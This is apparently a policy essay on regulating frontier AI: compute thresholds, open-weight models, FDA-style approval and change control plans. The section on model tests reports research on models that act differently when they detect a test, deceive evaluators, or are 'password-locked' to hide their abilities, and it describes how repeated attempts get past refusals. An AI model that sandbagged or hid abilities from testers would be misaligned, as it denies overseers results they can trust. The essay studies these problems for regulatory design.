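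Even so, some important models already seem to fall below the threshold. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations and training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's threshold and California's. Its estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, because the companies do not publish them.

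Developers can also get more from a model by using more computation when they run it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. None of the existing thresholds includes the computation used to run a model. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 blueprint, has since called fixed thresholds "shortsighted" (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

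The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. The blueprint suggested doing this with a formula tied to benchmark results, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

But a lower threshold also covers developers with less money. At the threefold rate, a threshold lowered to keep pace would be near 4 × 10^24 after three years, and a training run of that size would cost about $4 million at 2023 prices. This follows from defining the frontier by danger, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* noted would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art. Some of the blueprint's authors preferred to cover only models that push beyond existing ones. That would spare small developers, but the law would stop covering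 a dangerous capability once it was no longer new.

A fixed threshold still has some use if the richest developers reach each dangerous capability first, because regulators would then examine it before it spread. The lag of open-weight models suggests roughly how long regulators would have. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. A licence for the leading companies might therefore give the rest of the world between four and ten months to prepare, which would be useful only if somebody spent the time fixing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

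### Models that nobody can recall

The post-release standards assume that the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control at release, and people who download the parameters can train the safeguards away. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

The comparison with drugs is weak here because copies of a model don't run out. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it, and the tablets already sold are used up or expire. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few specialised chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train.

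For an open-weight model, then, the hybrid regime is reduced to the decision whether to allow release, which has to be right the first time. Yet tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities, which "Frontier AI Regulation" calls the unexpected capabilities problem. The paper cautiously concludes that developers should not openly release potentially dangerous frontier models until they can show that doing so is safe, though it calls open release of other models an important public good. A regulator that took the unexpected capabilities problem seriously might never find enough evidence to approve an open frontier model.

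In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An American licence would not have bound Z.ai in China, and no regulator can now recall the copies of the model.

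### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, reviewed a draft of the blueprint with permission. He argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that the blueprint's safety rules could make society much less safe.

He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so the only way to guarantee safety is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people with the full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few companies that have full models, and anyone who steals from them, will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. The board that grants the licences would also become one of the most powerful bodies in the world, and an obvious target for capture.

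Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical laboratories. He thought open models would let many more people find and counter threats. He also thought there was time to wait, and quoted an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was less than 1 per cent, which looks far too low in 2026.

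*Frontier AI Regulation* lists concentration of power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture among the risks of its own proposal. To reduce them, it suggests acting against abuses of market dominance, supporting wide access to low-risk systems, and requiring officials to wait before taking jobs in the industry. The proposal does not require a guarantee of safety, since its third grade allows a risky model onto the market with safeguards.

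These remedies do not address Howard's main point, however. Competition law can stop a company from overcharging its customers, but it would still leave them without the full model. The problem can also arise without a licence, as the export controls on two Anthropic models showed in June 2026.

Howard's case against regulating development has held up less well. He argued that models do no harm until someone uses them, but the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment. Even if a test counts as a use, rules aimed at customers and applications would not have covered this one.

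Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers is still disputed, and the blueprint lists the question among its uncertainties. The Firefox result favours attackers, at least until updates reach users. Anderljung and Korinek accepted in 2024 that if small open models came to dominate anyway, regulators might have to concentrate on how people use them, as Howard had wanted from the start.

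## Approval in two stages on the model of drug regulation

The 2023 blueprint named two licences, one to develop a frontier model and one to deploy it, but did not work out how an agency would grant either. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the process in detail. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before release, with tests in between and inspections afterwards. This is the fullest version of the idea often called an "FDA for AI". Marcus asked the Senate for one in 2023, and the US government considered an FDA-style order in May 2026.

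The slogan "an FDA for AI" refers to approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts test evidence about it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the regulator can insist on proper tests because it can refuse the product, and that companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standards are stricter than their own. They doubt that approval regulation suits frontier AI, at least for now.

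### From the first trial to withdrawal

A drug company first tests a promising molecule in the laboratory and on animals. To test it in people, the company needs permission from the FDA, which has up to 30 days to review the trial plan, and approval from an ethics board. Trials then run in three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, gives typical sizes and lengths for these trials.

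| Phase | Volunteers | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100, usually healthy | Several months | Find a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred, with the disease | Up to two years | See whether the drug works and what side effects it has |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Confirm that it works and look for rarer reactions |

The FDA generally wants at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Its reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide. They approve the drug for a stated use, with an agreed label. The company needs further approval to market it for another disease.

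Even the largest of these trials is too small to settle whether a drug is safe. If a drug causes liver failure at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 3,000 patients, 3/n is 1 in 1,000. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000 could therefore get through the trial without a single case, and if a million people then took it, about 1,000 would suffer liver failure. The trial could also miss harms more common than this, because some of the volunteers get a placebo or an older treatment instead of the drug.

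Trials do miss risks. About a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, usually a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how treatments fare after animal tests, cites this finding from a 2017 study in JAMA by Downing and colleagues. The share was higher among new cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted 52 of these from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 had later safety actions, typically about two years after approval. Only two of the 36 left the market for safety reasons, and most of the others got new warnings.

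This is why the FDA has powers over a drug after approving it. It can require further studies, change the label, restrict who may prescribe or dispense the drug, and withdraw approval. Some of these powers are fairly recent. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Congress responded in 2007 by ordering the FDA to build a national system that searches health records for signs of harm, as *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* recounts.

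Companies are slower to produce evidence once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies but had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. Similar delays would be a problem for any AI scheme that allows a model to be released early on a promise of later tests, because frontier models may be obsolete well before five years have passed.

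### Permission to train, then permission to release

*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mostly from aircraft certification and partly from drug trials. It proposes a new agency within the Energy Department, the Federal AI Administration, to regulate any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. For each large project, a board of agency staff and independent experts would decide whether the developer may go on to the next stage.

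To get permission to train, the developer would submit:

- the model's design, training data and planned uses
- a training timetable, with the amount of computation
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training
- safety measures that match those forecasts
- proof that the data centres are secure enough against theft

The proposal gives developers a reason to forecast a model's abilities accurately. A developer that predicts too much ability must pay for security it doesn't need, and one that predicts too little risks having its training run stopped. During training, the developer would test saved versions of the model against the forecasts. If a model had already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was still improving fast, the board could order a pause.

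While the model trains, the agency and the developer would draw up a list of safety requirements and a plan of experiments to test each one. Such requirements can be very specific, as they are in aviation, where one American rule requires emergency lights to keep working for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA, the aviation regulator, also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Training a frontier model takes months, so most of this planning should add little delay.

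The developer would then run the experiments, using the best techniques available to users for drawing out a model's abilities. The agency would have full access to the model, including its parameters. It would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which, and could add its own private tests. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more limited way.

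Approval would cover only the kinds of deployment named in a certificate, and any other use would be illegal, including use inside the company. This is stricter than drug law, which lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. After release, the developer would have to report incidents and work with the agency to retest the model as people found new ways to get more capability from it. Inspectors would visit, and the agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate would not expire. A developer that retrained its model to fix a fault would notify the agency, which could repeat some of the tests while the model stayed in use.

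No known model had reached 10^26 operations when *Certified Safe* appeared. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 has since passed that threshold, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released within weeks of Grok 4, has not. The agency could make exceptions to cover unusual models below the threshold, but it would have to do so often. Otherwise, which developers it examined would depend on how efficiently they train their models.

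### Five problems without a solution

*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical problems by how badly they threaten its own scheme. It calls five of them "deep", meaning the scheme will fail without much more work on them.

Two of the five concern the decision to release. Nobody yet knows how to write a list of requirements complete enough that any model meeting them all is safe, or how to prove that a model meets each one. An aviation regulator can list what goes wrong on aircraft because it has decades of accidents to learn from. A list for AI would have to include harms that have never happened, and harms that arise only when several smaller failures coincide.

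A developer might also deploy a model in secret, or get one model certified and release another. Fear of detection may not deter a company that believes it is close to an extremely valuable system. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

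The compute threshold is another deep problem. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that a model with the capabilities of a 10^26-operation run, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. The agency would then need to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but raise it to keep its workload manageable. The falling cost also undermines the paper's grade of "shallow" for the risk of having too many firms to supervise. *Certified Safe* gives that grade because few firms can afford to train frontier models, but the reasoning holds only if the agency stops supervising models whose capabilities are no longer at the frontier.

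The last of the five is delay. American developers are seldom more than a year ahead of their rivals, so a review as long as the FDA's could use up most of their lead. *Certified Safe* suggests that reviews might get faster with experience, and notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

Staffing receives a less severe grade, though it might deserve a worse one. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, while only about 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to be funded as well as regulators of other dangerous industries, and cites the British nuclear regulator, with about 700 staff, as a benchmark. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect.

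### Why a molecule is easier to regulate

Carpenter and Ezell's main objection is that drug approval depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because the drug industry already meets them. The first is a stable product. Patients get the same molecule from the pharmacy that was tested in the trial, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of people who took it. An AI model changes when someone retrains it or connects it to other software, and it is then unclear whether the earlier tests still apply or whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others.

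Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have long measured how often this happens and what it leads to. With AI, some harms are foreseeable but nobody can give them a probability, and there are others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

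A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and if it fails its trials, it poses little danger once the company shelves it. An AI model that fails its tests may still be worth stealing, and the thief can use it on people who never consented. Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules, and their models can still do harm elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicine.

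Many organisations may contribute to one AI product. A small company that builds a service on someone else's model can remove safeguards or add new abilities, but it may lack the staff and access to test what it has made. AI also has few counterparts to the licensed doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and insurers that help enforce the FDA's decisions. An insurer, for example, normally won't pay for an unapproved drug.

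Two of the objections, theft and secret development, are reasons to regulate before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. The large number of small companies matters less if the main concern is the most capable models, since only a few firms train those. The objection about unknown harms is the hardest to answer, because it applies to any list of requirements, however long. Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest obstacles to be the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing strict tests and restrictions.

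### Why model tests are weaker evidence than trials

A drug trial works because the volunteers resemble the patients who will later take the drug. Unlike patients, some of a model's users are trying to make it fail.

Suppose a developer sends its model 300,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000. That rate would be excellent for a drug, but it would give someone who made 300,000 similar attempts a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A simple program can make that many attempts. The person could then publish the wording that worked, and it might work nearly every time for anyone who copied it. A skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal.

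Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Carpenter and Ezell cite research from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. *Certified Safe* cites an experiment in which chatbots deceived their evaluators. More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because good results would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

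Drug trials have a milder version of the problem, since patients often feel better just from being treated. Researchers correct for this by giving some patients a placebo. Testers have no equivalent correction for a model that recognises a test, although they can make their tests look more like ordinary use.

A developer could even train a model to hide its abilities. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which researchers have trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. A dishonest company could submit one for approval, much as Volkswagen submitted its cars. Honest companies can also get misleading results, for example because the test questions were in the training data and the model may have memorised the answers.

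Because of these weaknesses, a regulator can rely on tests more safely to block a release than to approve one. If a model helps a tester design a working cyberattack, the danger is real whether or not the model could tell it was being tested, but a refusal or failure is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. This is a problem for approval regulation, under which the developer must prove that the product is safe.

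Model tests have some advantages over drug trials. Most take hours or weeks instead of years. A regulator with its own copy can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which is impossible with patients. Dangerous experiments need not hurt anyone if the test environment is sealed, though the Hugging Face break-in showed that a seal can fail. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining several methods, including tests in realistic settings and attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. In 2024 researchers were only beginning to apply that last method to large models.

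### The case for copying the FDA anyway

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended an approval gate for general-purpose models despite knowing of many of these difficulties. Its study drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared AI mainly with the riskiest class of medical devices, which includes some software. These devices are a better comparison than drugs because the FDA lets medical software onto the market with more uncertainty than it would accept in a drug, and then monitors it continuously.

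The institute argues that requiring approval works best once a risk has become visible but before it can spread. For general-purpose models, it places that point just before release. It would require a second approval for critical uses, such as medicine, because some risks become visible only when someone decides what to use a model for. Independent auditors would examine the model before approval. After release, both the developer and the companies that host a model would have to suspend it if it proved harmful. Suspension would make an open-weight model harder to find but would not affect private copies.

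The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group often critical of the AI industry, would focus on how AI is used. It thinks the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications, which can be checked for safety and effectiveness, and that the problems of applying it to general-purpose models may be intractable. *Certified Safe* replies that regulating applications would come too late to prevent theft and would miss what developers do with models internally. It adds that regulators of applications lack enough access to the underlying model to judge it. The reply is convincing about theft and internal use, but it does not make the safety of a general-purpose model any easier to prove.

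Supporters also say that a regulator can manage without exact probabilities. The FAA limits the expected casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* suggests that if a risk is below a clearly unacceptable level, developers should be required to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators would still have to decide what is unacceptable, but they could do that by judgement, as they do for many other hazards.

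AI Now Institute also notes that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe, so that the public doesn't have to prove afterwards that it caused harm. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and needing approval gives them a reason to share that knowledge. They will also need approval for their next model, and a company caught cheating could expect a slower and stricter review. *Certified Safe* concludes that only extraordinary circumstances would tempt a developer to evade the rules. That seems too hopeful, because Boeing also depended on its regulator's goodwill, yet it concealed what it knew about the 737 MAX during certification, and 346 people died in two crashes.

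Carpenter and Ezell don't regard the poor fit as permanent. The FDA began without the power to approve drugs before sale. A 1906 law only let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. In 1937 a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people because its maker had checked its flavour and appearance but not whether it was poisonous. Congress required evidence of safety the next year and proof of effectiveness in 1962. The science of clinical trials developed alongside these laws, and each improved the other. Reporting rules and voluntary tests might similarly prepare the way for AI approval.

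This gradual route is the most realistic for the release decision, because the tests that decision needs do not exist yet. Regulators could require permission to train sooner, since it depends largely on things inspectors can already check, such as security and the planned amount of computation. Waiting is still risky. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI might create conditions that are hard to escape. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA was able to recover the remaining 234 gallons of the elixir by sending out nearly all its inspectors and chemists. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to act before an AI disaster happens.

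## FDA change control plans and models that keep changing

An approval covers the version of a product that the regulator examined, but a frontier model, unlike a drug, keeps changing after release. Its developer may retrain it, which alters its weights (the trained parameters). The developer may also rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. These other changes can also affect what users get, even though they leave the model itself unchanged.

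Requiring a new approval for every change to a model would delay improvements and repairs, including repairs to a safeguard that someone had just broken. But if no changes needed approval, a developer could win approval for a cautious version and replace it a week later. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices that contain AI. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm could diverge from the version the agency reviewed if it keeps learning.

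The FDA uses the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to regulate models that keep changing. A manufacturer lists future changes in its application, along with the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

### The legal basis

The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. At the time, a manufacturer might need a new submission for any software change that created or altered a risk of significant harm, changed the controls on such a risk, or significantly affected the device's performance. Manufacturers retrain AI models to improve performance, so the most useful updates were also the most likely to need review.

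Congress put change control plans into law on 29 December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the US Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has accepted. The rule covers high-risk devices, which need full approval, and devices that need only clearance. To get clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

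The FDA may accept a change control plan only if the device is safe and effective "without any change", so a manufacturer can't get a deficient device onto the market by promising to improve it later. The same rule for AI would stop a developer from releasing a model before adding the necessary safeguards.

The statute also limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A company seeking clearance for a new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, even if the manufacturer has since changed the older device under a plan. Without this rule, each new device could resemble the last while moving further from anything the agency had examined.

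The FDA gives the details in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on 4 December 2024. According to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency reissued it on 18 August 2025. The 2025 version keeps the same three parts and, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, includes a flowchart and example scenarios. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, proposes such plans for medical devices in general.

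### The three parts of a plan

A change control plan has three parts. According to an FDA presentation, the description of modifications sets out what the manufacturer intends the algorithm to become, and the modification protocol sets out how it will change while remaining safe and effective. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that the description of modifications list only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Three kinds may qualify:

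- better performance after retraining on new data of the same type
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner
- use in a particular group of patients within the population that the FDA has already authorised

The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same update. The FDA will consider plans that let a device update itself, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how much such updates can change the device.

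The modification protocol has four components. First, the manufacturer describes how it will manage data, including how it will keep the test data away from anyone who trains the model. Second, it explains how it will retrain the model, including which parts may change and what will prompt a new round. Third, it sets in advance the measures, statistical tests and pass marks for evaluating performance. Fourth, it explains how it will install updates, tell users about them and monitor the device afterwards.

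Each new version should be compared with the original device as well as with the version it replaces. Suppose a device detects 95 per cent of cases, and each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates the device could detect only 85 per cent without failing a test, a decline that comparison with the original would catch.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change and describes the benefits and risks, including bias. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is one reason to keep the list of changes short, since three changes that can be made in any combination give eight possible versions of the device, and twenty give more than a million.

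### Changes outside a plan, and failed tests

A manufacturer cannot use a change control plan to change what a device is for. One of the FDA's examples is software that helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. The manufacturer's plan lets it add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification. It would need a new submission to use a thermal camera or to offer a version for patients to use themselves, since patients using it without a doctor face risks that the plan does not address.

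The manufacturer must also follow the method in its protocol. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even though the FDA had accepted the change itself.

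If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The existing version can stay on the market because the FDA has already found it safe.

If a manufacturer breaks the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which means that nobody may sell it across state lines, and the FDA can seek to seize devices or obtain an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

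The FDA does not see the test results before each update. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records, so a plan's reliability depends on the company's internal controls. For devices that need full approval, the agency must reject a plan if it finds that the company's manufacturing methods or controls break FDA quality rules. A PCCP therefore replaces some approvals with continuing supervision, which makes it a poor fit for a regulator without inspectors.

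### How often manufacturers use plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 per cent) had change control plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The plans suit radiology well because specialists can usually go back to an image and agree on what the device should have found.

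The public sees only part of a plan. The FDA recommends that published summaries include the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear of updates, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. The summaries also may not be thorough. Only 77 of the summaries for the same 168 devices gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, which the FDA considers important for judging whether a device works for everyone.

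*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a manufacturer's update to a device under a change control plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on a locked set of test cases from patients whose data had not been used in training. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in patient subgroups.

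The FDA's guidance does not mention generative AI, but it applies to AI-enabled devices in general, so it does not rule out a plan for a generative one. However, all six of its worked examples are devices with a narrow task, and a manufacturer would have to persuade the agency that changes to a chatbot can be just as specific and testable.

### A plan for an X-ray reader

This example of a plan for a simple device adapts one of the FDA's, with invented numbers. A program examines chest X-rays of hospital patients and moves any that seem to show a misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes it flags, and its specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes it does not flag. The manufacturer wants to retrain the program every year on new X-rays.

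The plan requires sensitivity of at least 90 per cent and specificity of at least 85 per cent. It includes specificity because a program that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. The test set contains 1,000 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists have agreed on the right answer for each.

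A score on 1,000 X-rays only estimates how the program will perform on all patients, so the plan requires the lower end of the score's 95 per cent confidence interval to be above the floor. For a score p on n X-rays, the lower end is roughly p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the first retrained version flags 930 of the 1,000 misplaced tubes, or 93 per cent. The lower end of the interval is about 91 per cent, so it passes on sensitivity. If it also passes on specificity, the manufacturer can install it without asking the FDA. The next year's version flags 910, or 91 per cent. That is above the floor, but the lower end of the interval is about 89 per cent, so the version fails and hospitals keep the earlier one.

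The manufacturer might also find that it could train the program on the same X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. It could not add that function under this plan, however accurate, because the FDA reviewed the program only for finding misplaced tubes.

### The same form for a frontier model

A frontier developer that tried to fill in the same form would get stuck in several places.

| Part of the plan | X-ray reader | Frontier model |
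|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag misplaced feeding tubes for a radiologist | Help almost anyone with almost anything |
| Planned change | Retrain yearly on X-rays of the same kind | Retrain for better reasoning and coding |
| Test set | 3,000 X-rays with agreed answers | Tests for known dangers, with no representative sample of future requests |
| Pass mark | 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity | Possible for particular tests, but not for safety as a whole |
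| Expected effect | Small shifts in two measured rates | Better scores, and perhaps abilities that nobody planned |
| If the new version fails | Keep the earlier version | Keep the earlier version |
| If a fault appears after the update | Restore the earlier version | Restore the earlier version, unless the weights are public |

The FDA can accept changes to a device in advance because they must keep it within an intended use that the agency has already reviewed. That limit doesn't work for a model intended for general assistance, because hardly any change could take it outside that use. A developer could instead list prohibited uses, which would set rules for users but would not show a regulator whether the next version will be better at the things on the list.

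A test set is less reliable for a frontier model than for software that reads X-rays. Next year's X-rays will look much like this year's, but nobody can draw a similar sample of the requests that a frontier model will receive, and attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers left out. Test sets also become less reliable with reuse, because a company can end up adjusting its product to the test. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it. A frontier developer that tests every few weeks would have this problem far sooner than a manufacturer that tests once a year.

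The effect of retraining is the hardest part of a change control plan to specify. The FDA's guidance gives a mild example of this difficulty, involving software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the software to improve its sensitivity. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate do not change, but the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan did not include it.

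That rule works for a monitor because the manufacturer decides what the device displays. Users of a frontier model can type in any request, so they can find and use a new ability that the developer has never advertised or even noticed. A PCCP also depends on knowing roughly what retraining will do. According to the 2023 blueprint, frontier developers often don't know this, which it calls the unexpected capabilities problem.

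### How the 2026 proposals define a change that matters

None of the main 2026 proposals copies the FDA's change control plans, but each needs some rule for when a developer must reassess a changed model. The 2023 blueprint and the 2024 Senate bill did not specify one.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are offering a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, because a developer has to assess the risk of changes that need a risk assessment. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria. Developers with large enough revenue and spending would also have to explain in their safety frameworks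 how they decide whether a change is substantial.

A developer would have to publish a report on any new model or substantial modification before or at the time of deployment. The bill does not define "new." Retraining need not change how a model is deployed, so a developer that retrained a model and released it under the same name with the same features could argue that the result was neither new nor substantially modified.

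For the largest developers, the bill has a second safeguard that does not depend on this definition. A government-licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would keep each of them under review. If the IVO concluded that a material change or an emergent ability had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification.

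The bill covers modified models much more thoroughly in its provisions on emergency orders. By default, an order against a model would also apply to versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. It calls for "clear thresholds" for when later versions need another evaluation but does not suggest any. It also recommends that the process protect iterative deployment, in which developers release a series of improved versions and learn from each. Both aims are reasonable, but the thresholds determine how much the requirement covers. If the thresholds are high, CAISI might evaluate one model and none of its next five versions.

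Anthropic (2026) bases its rule on danger instead of product features. A developer would publish a new system card when it makes generally available a model that is materially more capable than any it has deployed before in one of four areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also publish one for a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

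The two more detailed definitions give different answers for common changes:

| Change | FRONTIER Act: substantial modification? | Anthropic: new system card? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining makes the model much better at cyberattacks, with no new features | Unclear, unless the result counts as a new model | Yes |
| The model gains a tool for controlling a user's computer | Probably, as a new feature | Only if it adds materially to a listed danger |
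| The developer loosens a filter on biology questions | Unclear | Yes, if the safeguards become materially weaker |
| The developer releases the weights | Yes, the bill names this | Probably, because users could remove the safeguards |
| Ten small updates add up to a large gain in ability | Perhaps at no point | Perhaps at no point |

The last row shows the problem that the FDA avoids by comparing each version with the original. Anthropic's rule compares a model with the developer's most capable deployed model, so the baseline rises whenever a more capable one is released. Ten small updates could each fall short of "materially more capable". The risk reports that Anthropic proposes would partly address this, because developers would have to discuss material changes in ability since the previous report at least every six months. But a report published after the tenth update would come too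 late to inform a decision about any of them. It would be better to compare each version with the last one that outsiders had tested.

Anthropic's trigger is still the best of the three, because a model's danger depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. But a developer cannot know whether a version is materially more capable without testing it, so the rule needs at least a short test of every version. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is easier to enforce, since anyone can see that a developer has added a feature or published a model's weights. A good rule could combine the two by listing visible changes that always require a new assessment and requiring a short capability test for everything else.

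### What a plan for a frontier model could cover

A plan would work best for safeguards that are separate from the model. One such safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that reads requests and blocks those that seem dangerous. Like the X-ray reader, it has one task and gives a yes-or-no answer, and experts can agree on the right answer for most requests. The regulator could agree in advance to let a developer retrain its classifier as often as it likes, as long as each version stays within tested limits.

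Such a plan might require the new classifier to block at least 98 per cent of a hidden set of dangerous requests and no more than 1 per cent of harmless ones. An outside tester would hold the set, so that the developer could not train on it, and would keep adding newly discovered attacks. A harder set would lower the score even if the classifier had not changed, so the tester should also run the approved version on the new set and reject any replacement that does worse than it.

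Even then, a good score would show only that the update had not made the classifier more vulnerable to the attacks that testers knew about. It would not prove that the classifier could withstand a determined attacker. But for a change within a plan, this comparison with the existing version is roughly what a regulator needs, provided that it has already accepted that version's risk.

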